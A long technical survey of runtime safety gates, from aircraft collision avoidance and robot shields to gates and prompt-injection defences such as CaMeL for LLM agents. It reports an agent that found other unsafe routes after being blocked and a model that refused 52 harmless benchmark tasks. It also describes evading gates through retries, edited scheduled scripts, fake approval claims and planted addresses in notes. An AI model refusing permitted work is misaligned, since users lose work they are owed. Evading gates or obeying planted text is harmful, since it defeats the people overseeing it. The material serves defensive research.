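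A suitable *h* is much harder to find for more complicated machines. The exact method calculates the largest recoverable set by working backwards from the failures. Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous state variables. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate *h* for larger systems, but a learned function comes with no guarantee unless somebody verifies it separately.

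### Shielding a learner

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. On a physical machine, some of these actions could cause damage. A shield prevents this by removing unsafe actions from the program's options before it chooses.

The specification for a shield is often a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. An example for a lift is "whenever the lift is moving, the doors are closed". A computer combines the formula with a model of the system and works out which actions could lead to a violation.

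Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a charger at one end. In each step it moves one cell towards the charger, moves one cell away or waits, and each choice uses one unit of charge. The specification is "always, the robot has charge left or is at the charger". The computer first marks every state that breaks this rule. It then marks every state from which all three actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The first repetition marks the states where the robot has one unit of charge and is two or more cells away, the second marks those where it has two units and is three or more cells away, and so on. The unmarked states are those with at least as many units of charge as cells to the charger.

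The shield removes any action that leads to a marked state. A robot three cells from the charger may do anything if it has five units of charge. With four it may wait or return, and with three it can only return. The model covers only charge and distance, so the same shield works whatever job the robot is learning.

A shield can speed up learning by preventing failures, which often end a trial early. If one action in four is fatal, an untrained system that chooses at random survives ten steps only about 6% of the time, so it rarely reaches the later parts of the task. The shield need not reduce the final reward, as long as it blocks only actions that would make a violation unavoidable, because the best safe strategy never uses those. A more cautious shield may block actions that the best safe strategy does use, and more training cannot recover the lost reward.

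Phan and colleagues' rover experiment gives some support for this. Retraining the rover's network with penalties for proposing unsafe actions improved it far more than much longer ordinary training did. But the network was already partly trained, and unsafe actions were penalised instead of removed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a shield. Hsu and colleagues also describe work by Akametalu and colleagues, who made the learner's reward depend on how close the system was to the edge of the safe set. The filter then intervened less often, which improved learning.

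The alternative to filtering is to leave every action available and subtract reward for dangerous ones. Hobbs and colleagues object that the right penalty is hard to choose and that penalties don't guarantee safety once the system is in use. But a learner trained only behind a shield may not learn to avoid danger at all. Phan and colleagues found this problem in pole-balancing networks trained only on corrected actions. In that case, the shield must stay in place after training.

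### The F-16 ground-collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The aircraft then automatically rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed with Lockheed Martin, takes over from the pilot by replacing their commands with one fixed manoeuvre. Strictly speaking, this makes it a Simplex design in which the untrusted component is the pilot. It has been in service long enough to show whether people will accept a system that overrides them.

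Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. According to AFRL, it uses satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. A pilot can therefore dive steeply at the ground without triggering the system, as long as a recovery is still possible.

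Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened too early would be useless to them. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

To define interference, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still cleared the ground. Based on the results, the developers counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance only if it began with at least 1.5 seconds to spare. The aircraft in the Arizona dive was losing over 900 feet a second, so it would have fallen about 1,400 feet in that time.

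Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and for low flying they can choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. Hobbs and colleagues note that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command counted 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights, the last in 2010. If real emergencies resemble the tests, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries would fail. The same article cites an estimate that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

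AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page written in 2019 or later, credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

More operators want such systems. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes control of its F-16s when they are about to crash. Installation can be slow, however. After one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, but in October Liberty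 Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported that the new flight software was still in testing.

### Guardrails in flight

Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that shares control with the pilot instead. The team tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments, and believes this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

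Their aircraft model has eight state variables, and the usual optimisation would have needed gradients that are expensive to calculate at that size. Guardrails avoids it. In each cycle the computer simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin *m* to any limit along the way. The aircraft then receives the command

(1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (backup command), with λ = e^(−β*m*).

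The constant β sets how suddenly the backup takes over. With β = 1, the backup has a weight of 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at 1, and 100% at 0.

The team completed 14 test points in five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and position. The pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to cross each in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept at least partial control. In another test, the pilot tried to turn across a boundary, and Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it.

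The filter never commanded more than the 4 g limit, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The model also leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the weight λ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this motion by giving the backup more weight, but they preferred to leave the pilot more control.

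Guardrails also activated further from the floor than necessary. This is hard to avoid with the formula, because λ depends on where the aircraft is and not on the pilot's command. Near a limit, the blend therefore alters even safe commands, whereas a filter that finds the nearest safe action would leave them unchanged.

A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. They show that the filter can contain a hostile pilot, which is demanding, but none of them used an AI controller. Singletary also runs a company that develops such filters for robots.

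### What the aviation standard asks for

Engineers who want to put an unverified controller on an unmanned aircraft can follow ASTM International's runtime assurance standard, F3269. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standard requires verification of the monitor, the switching logic and the recovery functions. The controller itself does not have to meet the verification standards for conventional flight software, which a neural network usually could not meet. The first version of F3269 was based on Simplex, and the second also allows filters.

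As with Neural Simplex, a developer can then retrain the network and keep the safety evidence for the parts around it. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and not replace it. A controller that constantly needed correcting would rarely finish its job and would rely on the monitor far more often.

The standard allows several recovery functions on one aircraft, and these can conflict, for example when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to leave its permitted airspace. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and so may cross the airspace boundary while avoiding the ground. A single system that accounts for both limits could look for a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate functions are easier to verify individually, but the logic that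 chooses between them is harder to verify.

### When a filter costs little, and when it makes a system timid

Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter allows the same performance as the best controller that obeys the safety requirement. Such a filter blocks only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible recoverable set, so it would not alter the actions of any controller that already obeys the requirement. Separate teams can then build the filter and the controller, with the first concerned only with safety and the second only with the task.

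Auto GCAS comes close to this ideal in practice. Ordinary flying seldom brings an F-16 within a second and a half of the point where it can no longer be saved, and the recovery predictions are good enough that the system can wait until then to act. Similarly, the neural network in the Simplex microgrid never triggered a switch in the runs that compared performance. Both the aircraft and the microgrid spend most of their time well away from their limits.

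For most robots, however, engineers cannot build the perfect filter, so they settle for a smaller permitted region. A safe region can still be useless. For example, a robot that never moves will not collide with anything in an otherwise empty room, but as Hsu and colleagues note, some customers may not want it.

The problem is worst around people. To guarantee safety, the filter must account for anything a person nearby might do, so in a crowd every path may seem dangerous. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway and ended up taking the exit.

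A filter can also leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle it could easily go around. Suppose the controller commands the robot to drive straight ahead at 3 m/s toward a wide obstacle. Once the robot is as close as the filter permits, it can move sideways but not forward. The filter chooses the safe command nearest to the original, which is to stop, because any sideways movement would be further from what was commanded. If the controller keeps sending the same command, the robot stays there indefinitely, even though a planner that accounted for the filter would have steered around the obstacle.

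Several groups have therefore given the controller a model of its own filter. In one experiment that Hsu and colleagues describe, a planner that could anticipate the filter swerved gently around a small car that was edging towards it. Giving the controller this model improves performance, and the guarantee still holds because the filter checks every command. The other remedy is to guard against a narrower range of human behaviour, for example by assuming that other drivers obey the traffic rules. This gives the robot more freedom to move, but the guarantee then holds only while the other drivers behave as assumed.

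## When the guarantee holds for any component behind the gate

Developers replace AI models every few months, and a safety argument that depended on the model would have to be redone each time. A gate is meant to avoid this, since an engineer can retrain the neural network in a Simplex or filter design without changing the proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out the conditions this requires. Their theorem covers any untrusted component, even a hostile one that knows the system's true state and which actions the gate will accept, and it still holds if someone swaps the component during a run.

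### The conditions and the bound

In their version, the gate draws up a set of acceptable actions at every step. If the component's proposal is in the set, the system carries it out, and otherwise the fallback takes over. An action counts as safe here if it keeps the system in the recoverable set. The guarantee has three conditions:

- The component can affect the world only through the gate, and nothing in its output can loosen the check.
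- The set as a whole is sound, meaning that it contains no unsafe action.
- Engineers have certified the fallback in advance.

The first condition rules out some tempting shortcuts, such as skipping the check whenever the component reports high confidence. A hostile component could then avoid the check by always reporting high confidence. The gate may still safely narrow its set to the actions that the component suggests.

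Under these conditions,

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε_t + η.

Γ is the probability that, at some time in the run, the true state lies outside the range of states the gate treats as possible. ε_t is the probability that the gate's set at step *t* includes an action that would be unsafe in some state in that range. η is the probability that the certificate for the fallback does not hold.

Suppose that Γ and η are both 0.001 and that each ε_t is 0.00001. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.001, or 1.2%, and most of it comes from the errors at each step. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check that admits only actions that are safe across the whole range. Every ε_t is then zero, and the bound falls to 0.2%. In the original Simplex design the gate also has the exact state, so only η remains.

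The bound has no term for the component. A poor component triggers the fallback more often, which reduces performance but not safety. For LLM agents the loss can be large, since *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that they often run out of turns before they can revise a blocked action.

### Why testing each proposal is not enough

Many gates test proposals one at a time instead of certifying a set. For example, a gate might wrongly admit each unsafe proposal with a probability of 5%, independently of its other errors. If a component keeps submitting unsafe proposals until one gets through, the probability that it succeeds within *k* tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50.

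This can happen even if the component is not hostile, because planners routinely retry after a refusal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that found other unsafe routes after a gate blocked the direct one.

These figures assume that the gate's errors are independent. If the gate made the same mistake on every proposal, the probability would stay at 0.05 however many times the component retried. If its errors never coincided, the probability would reach 0.50 after 10 tries and 1 after 20. With independent errors, keeping the probability at 0.05 requires an error rate of about 0.5% per proposal for 10 tries and 0.1% for 50. If the component can retry without limit, no error rate above zero is low enough.

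Certifying the set solves this because the uncertainty is then about the state, not about each proposal. Suppose a car's gate establishes with 95% confidence that an obstacle is between 30 and 34 m away, and admits only commands that are safe at every distance in that range. If the true distance is in the range, every command in the set is safe. If it isn't, the set may contain an unsafe command, but the chance of a wrong estimate is 5% however many commands the driving program tries. Safety over a whole run depends on all the estimates being right, so the bound uses Γ, a single probability for the run.

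Wan and colleagues prove that this is also the minimum the guarantee requires. With the worst possible component, the probability that the system carries out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains one. They do not claim that a sound set is necessary for avoiding harm. They call an action "unsafe" if it might leave the fallback unable to recover, and many such actions turn out well.

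### When two situations look the same

Their second theorem limits what any gate can achieve. Suppose an action is safe in situation A and unsafe in situation B. Let α be the probability that the gate's set contains an unsafe action in B, and β the probability that the gate refuses the safe action in A. Let δ measure how well the gate's evidence separates the situations: it is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both and 1 if it always tells them apart. (Formally, δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any event the gate can observe.) Then

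α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In B, the gate admits the action with probability at most α. The evidence in A differs by at most δ, so in A the gate admits the action with probability at most α + δ and otherwise refuses it. If the evidence is identical (δ = 0) and the designer tolerates a 1% risk in B (α = 0.01), the gate must refuse the action in A at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.5, it must still refuse at least 49% of the time.

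LLM agents face this problem because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. An instruction to pay £200 into an account can produce the same payment request whether it came from the user or from a web page. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, used a benchmark of agent tasks to build 123 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal ratings in the other 108. The gate therefore needs both the source of the instruction and a judge that can use it.

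Extra evidence helps only if it differs between the situations. If it doesn't, Wan and colleagues write that the designer can rule out B in advance, admit only actions that are safe in both situations, or hand over to the fallback. A payment gate might allow payments only to accounts that the user approved beforehand, so a planted order could do much less damage.

### What an LLM agent's gate can see

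*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) calls it an open question how to adapt ideas like Simplex to systems that a language model controls. The gate at least has an obvious place, in the program that runs the LLM agent. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run software, for example to send an email or edit a file. The program receives every call and can refuse it.

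However, *AGATE* (2026) notes that a call can start other processes or trigger remote services whose effects this program does not detect. An agent with permission to edit files might get around the gate by changing a script that another program runs every night, unless the same limits apply to that program. The theorem also assumes a single gate. A company that puts one gate on email and another on files would have to redo part of the analysis, because the information one gate needs may depend on what passed through the other.

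The gate must also have accurate information about the state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the text the model is working from and the changes the agent has made to the outside world. The developer can always restore the text by deleting the latest part, but can only partly undo the changes to the world. Much of what matters in the outside world is also hard to observe, such as who can read a shared folder or what the recipient of an email already knows.

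A gate that enforces a narrow rule needs far less information. To enforce a daily spending cap, it needs only the day's total, which it can calculate exactly if every payment passes through it. Γ is then zero, no matter how little other information the gate has.

### Whether anyone can predict the consequences

A simple equation describes the braking car, but no equation predicts what will happen after an email is sent. Even a software command can have effects that the gate does not predict. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that it may call a function that makes changes, so the word SELECT does not prove that the command changes nothing. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core is mathematically verified, but which relies on unverified assumptions about how outside tools behave.

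Predicting further ahead is harder still. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitors that check an agent while it runs offer guarantees for only the next step or a few steps, and realistic tasks have too many possible future states to search exhaustively. A Simplex gate also checks just one step ahead, but it checks against a recoverable set, and nobody knows how to compute such a set for open-ended office work.

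If a rule only forbids things, the gate can always fall back on refusing the action, because doing nothing cannot break such a rule. This gives an LLM agent an advantage over an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop. Refusing doesn't help with rules that require something to happen, such as Ray's example, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate has to allow the payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot reverse the payment afterwards. Stopping can also cause harm, for instance if the agent has moved half of a database, but that does not violate a rule that only forbids things.

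### Whether anyone can write down "unsafe"

Ray considers an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day, send anything after the user withdraws permission, or email personal data to anyone off an approved list. Ordinary code can enforce the payment cap with a running total for each recipient, and the withdrawal rule with a single yes-or-no value. For rules this simple, a program can also check in advance whether a rule could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule in a sufficiently expressive language, so designers have a reason to limit the language in which rules are written.

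The rule about personal data is different because checking it requires judging what the text means. A language model used as the judge will sometimes be wrong. A developer can calibrate it on known violations so that the probability of a violation during a task stays below a target. But this works only if the violations that occur in use resemble those in the calibration set, and a new model behind the gate may produce different ones. The developer must therefore test the judge again after each upgrade, which removes the main benefit of the gate.

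An attacker can also write text that misleads the judge. If this raises the judge's miss rate by *m* at each of *H* steps, Ray's bound on the risk rises from the target to the target plus *Hm*. For a 20-step task with a 10% target, an attack that adds two percentage points to the miss rate raises the bound to 50%. Even a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action made 8 of 11 judge models miss significantly more violations. Such claims don't affect the payment cap, because the code that enforces it never reads them.

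In a narrow field, experts can write down a good deal of what "unsafe" means. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models' advice on faults in a chemical reactor and a distillation column. For each process, people wrote a profile of its hazards, its procedures and what the model has authority to propose. Advice that identifies the fault correctly still fails if it relies on a suspect measurement or exceeds that authority, and a statement in the model's output that the situation requires more authority does not extend it. Writing these profiles takes expert work for every plant. The framework tests advice but does not control anything, and Misra and colleagues state that it inherits none of the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

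### Whether the agent can undo its actions

A gate could tolerate some mistakes if the fallback could reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for restoring things exactly:

- The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

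A backup can satisfy the first requirement, but it cannot undo the leak of a document that someone has already read. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools outside the mildest class, 115 are in the most severe one. These draft labels may be too lenient. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and moved 67 to a more severe class and only 6 to a milder one.

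Undoing a change can also do damage. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy erased edits that somebody else had made since. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping ones unresolved. In their database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes that an agent's software save the relevant state before any destructive action and require human approval for external actions it cannot reverse, such as sending an email. Few systems save state this way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

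### Harm spread over harmless steps

A gate that checks each tool call separately can approve every step of a harmful plan. Reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message are all ordinary office tasks, but together they can leak a secret. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec, which checks individual calls against hand-written rules, does not react to attacks of this kind because each call can satisfy its rule.

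The theory does not restrict a gate to single calls, however. Its state can include a history, such as the running total for payments. If the cap is £500 per recipient, the agent cannot exceed it by making fifty small payments. It could still pay ten recipients £500 each, so the designer needs to consider an overall cap as well.

A broad rule can cover combinations that nobody has listed. Waghmare and Sufi describe a gate that uses one. Once the agent has read any data, the gate classifies every later call that could send data out as most severe, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. This works without inferring the agent's intent, but it also holds up harmless messages.

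### The argument for three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can make an LLM agent safe. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three residents and bring water if they need it. The first layer compares the plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is allowed to work in the current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement, for example by limiting the arm's force as it hands over a glass.

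Each layer needs information that does not exist earlier. For example, a review of the plan cannot reveal that a resident will step into the corridor ten minutes later. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three stages must either leave one kind of danger unchecked or carry out all three checks inside one component. They count the second option as three layers with hidden boundaries.

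They are right about the timing, but that last clause makes the conclusion almost impossible to refute, because even a single gate that ran all three checks at the right moments would count as support for it. The argument shows that some checks must wait for information, but not how many components should do the checking. Separate components do let auditors estimate each one's reliability, which is a good practical reason to prefer them.

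The argument also assumes that the check on intent must come before any observation, because physical actions are often irreversible. But irreversibility only requires a check before acting. If a user tells an agent to pay an invoice only if it matches the order, nobody can tell whether the payment is authorised until the agent has read both documents. Observing can itself be harmful, as when a robot enters a bathroom with its camera on, but a gate can treat that as an action like any other. An agent that handles only email and files also has no arm to control. One gate that checks every tool call and keeps a record of earlier results could perform most of the functions of all three layers.

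To illustrate the combined guarantee, Bensalem and colleagues assume that the three layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If nothing is known about how their failures overlap, the probability that all three succeed is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. If success in one layer makes success in the next more likely, that probability might be 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, which still means a failure in about one task in seven. They present another formula as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound. It gives 0.830, while their exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826.

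These probabilities also depend on the plans that the model tends to produce, so a developer who replaces the model must estimate them again, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge. Wan and colleagues' bound avoids this by assuming the worst about every proposal, but it is only useful for rules that a gate can check almost perfectly.

### Which limits carry over

The limits in the first four rows of this table can keep their guarantee when the developer changes the model.

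| Limit on the agent | What the gate must know | Does the guarantee survive a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Write only inside one folder | Where the file really is | Yes |
| Spend at most £500 a day | The day's total | Yes |
| Connect only to listed addresses | The destination | Yes |
| Send nothing after the user withdraws permission | Whether permission still stands | Yes |
| Never send personal data to outsiders | What the text means | No, someone must measure the error rate again |
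| Do only what the user intended | What the user meant, and who gave each instruction | No |

A "yes" depends on other systems working correctly. The operating system must apply the folder limit to every program the agent starts, and the payment service must charge the amount the gate approved. The guarantee also covers only the limit as written. A payment below the cap can still go to a fraudster, and an agent can leak a secret through an address on the approved list. Adding a human reviewer does not extend the proof to such cases. The gate in *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it only once, but not that the reviewer made the right decision.

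Designers can sometimes replace a rule that depends on what a message means, such as "never send personal data to outsiders", with a cruder rule that a gate can enforce exactly, such as "send nothing to outsiders". The guarantee then holds for any model behind the gate, but the agent can no longer answer a customer's email.

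## Restricting what an LLM agent can do

A company that forbids its agent to write to outsiders loses a lot of useful work. It would lose less if it could restrict the agent only when someone else's text might be steering it. Prompt injection is the main reason for restricting it this way, because an agent that handles email must read whatever strangers send.

Developers have trained models to ignore planted instructions, marked untrusted text so that models can recognise it, and added filters to detect attacks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that these measures make attacks harder but do not guarantee protection. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites tests in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Most of these defences had previously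 been reported to stop almost all attacks.

Newer models resist attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models, each on the same 949 combinations of task and attack. The attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But they warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. Ladkin and Littlewood's condition that future inputs resemble the tested ones cannot be met here, because the attacker chooses the inputs after studying the system.

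Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they would rather give up generality. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. Such actions include more than obvious tool calls. For example, if the agent's reply contains a link to an attacker's server with a secret in the address, the attacker receives the secret when the user opens the link.

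### Six design patterns

The most restrictive pattern is the action-selector, in which the model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions. A customer-service bot might send a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings for passwords or payments. The results of an action never go back to the model, so text in an order or on a web page cannot influence it. For the same reason, the agent cannot do anything that depends on a result, such as summarising an email it has opened or looking up an order to decide whether to offer a refund.

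The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read tool results, but only after it has fixed the list of tool calls. If asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the agent plans to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, although it can change what the email says. The restriction also prevents the agent from handling a request such as "do whatever Julia's email asks", because it would have to plan the steps before reading the email.

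The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a tightly constrained answer. To find this month's invoices, the agent sends each file to its own model, which returns true if the file is an invoice and false otherwise. Another model then emails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause its model to mark it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats any other file. The pattern suits tasks that need only a number or a yes or no from each document, which excludes tasks such as finding contradictions between two contracts, because one model has to read both.

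Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a more flexible arrangement. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it in a variable, and the privileged model can have a message sent to the address in that variable without seeing it. Willison's example of a useful assistant was one that could add the action items from Julia's latest email to a to-do list. This design could copy the items to the list without the privileged model reading them, but it could not start work on them, because the privileged model would need to read them first.

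In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program in advance, including the calls to quarantined models. The program can contain loops and branches, so it can handle several possible results, but not one that the model did not foresee.

All these patterns assume that the user's own request is safe. Context-minimisation is for cases where it isn't, such as when the user is an attacker or has pasted in text from an attacker's website. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the request before the model writes its reply. This removes the instruction before it can affect the price, but it also removes any legitimate detail that the query didn't capture, such as a request for simple language.

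Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ten applications to see which patterns suited each. A file-management assistant could use four of the six patterns. They recommend only the dual-LLM pattern for a software engineering agent, which is one of the more general applications.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL turns code-then-execute into a working system and adds a gate. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first break in two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". It handles a request as follows:

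1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It does not see the data that the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It attaches tags to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs to understand a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format.
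4. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a policy for that tool. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or, as TechSpot notes, asks the user to confirm.

Suppose a user says, "Send the budget to the address Priya gave in Monday's meeting notes." The privileged model might write:

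```
notes = read_notes("Monday")
address = quarantined_model("Which address did Priya give?", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Priya's address with their own and added an instruction to delete the budget afterwards. The instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that deletes anything. The false address is more dangerous, because the quarantined model extracts it correctly and the program uses it as the recipient's address. Plan-then-execute and the plain dual-LLM pattern would both send the budget to the attacker, since they protect the choice of actions and the user chose to send the budget. Checking the format, as in map-reduce, would not help either, because the attacker's address is valid.

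CaMeL can stop the email with its tags:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `budget` | The user's files | The finance team |
| `notes` | A shared document | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |

A suitable policy requires every recipient of an attachment to have permission to read it. The attacker is not on the finance team, so the interpreter blocks the call or prompts the user. If Priya had given the address of a colleague in finance, the email would have gone out without a prompt.

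But Priya might have given the address of an outside auditor who really should receive the budget. The auditor's address has the same tags as the attacker's, and neither person is on the finance team. Wan and colleagues' second theorem implies that a gate that refuses the attack must also refuse the honest email. Only someone who recognises the auditor's address can tell the two apart. The policy also doesn't check whether the recipient is the right one, so an attacker who substituted the address of another member of the finance team would misdirect the email, though not leak the budget.

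### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found a larger loss of task performance. They divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator, an agent that receives the request and delegates parts of it. The division did not in itself make the tasks harder, since without CaMeL the five models completed about 68% of the 97 tasks on average in both the original and the multi-agent version.

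The table shows how often each model completed the tasks when there was no attack. Multi-CaMeL is the researchers' extension of CaMeL to several agents.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks only) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
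| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The row for Fable 5 excludes 52 harmless tasks that the model refused, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. The two strongest models lost far less performance than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that this design requires a smaller sacrifice for assurance as models get better at planning. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate by 5 points and Fable 5's by 21.

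Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. In one task, the agent had to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. Dora's site gave an email address, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's program used a different one that the model had guessed from the site's name. In a run with Multi-CaMeL, the same model's program extracted the right address, but told Dora that her site had a clean design and informative content. The model had written this feedback before the program fetched the page, which consisted of two short sentences and the attacker's instruction.

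The privileged model also needs a full description of what each tool returns, because it must write the code that processes the output before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks. They consider this a small job that a developer does once for each set of tools. The longer descriptions and the separate calls to the quarantined model also increase the number of tokens, the units of text that developers pay for.

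These experiments used CaMeL without any tool policies, so the completion rates do not show how many tasks a policy would have blocked or held for confirmation. The attack results cover attacks that change the agent's plan, but nothing in this configuration would have stopped the agent from using the false address in the meeting notes.

### When agents pass text to each other

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all exploited the point where one agent passes text to another.

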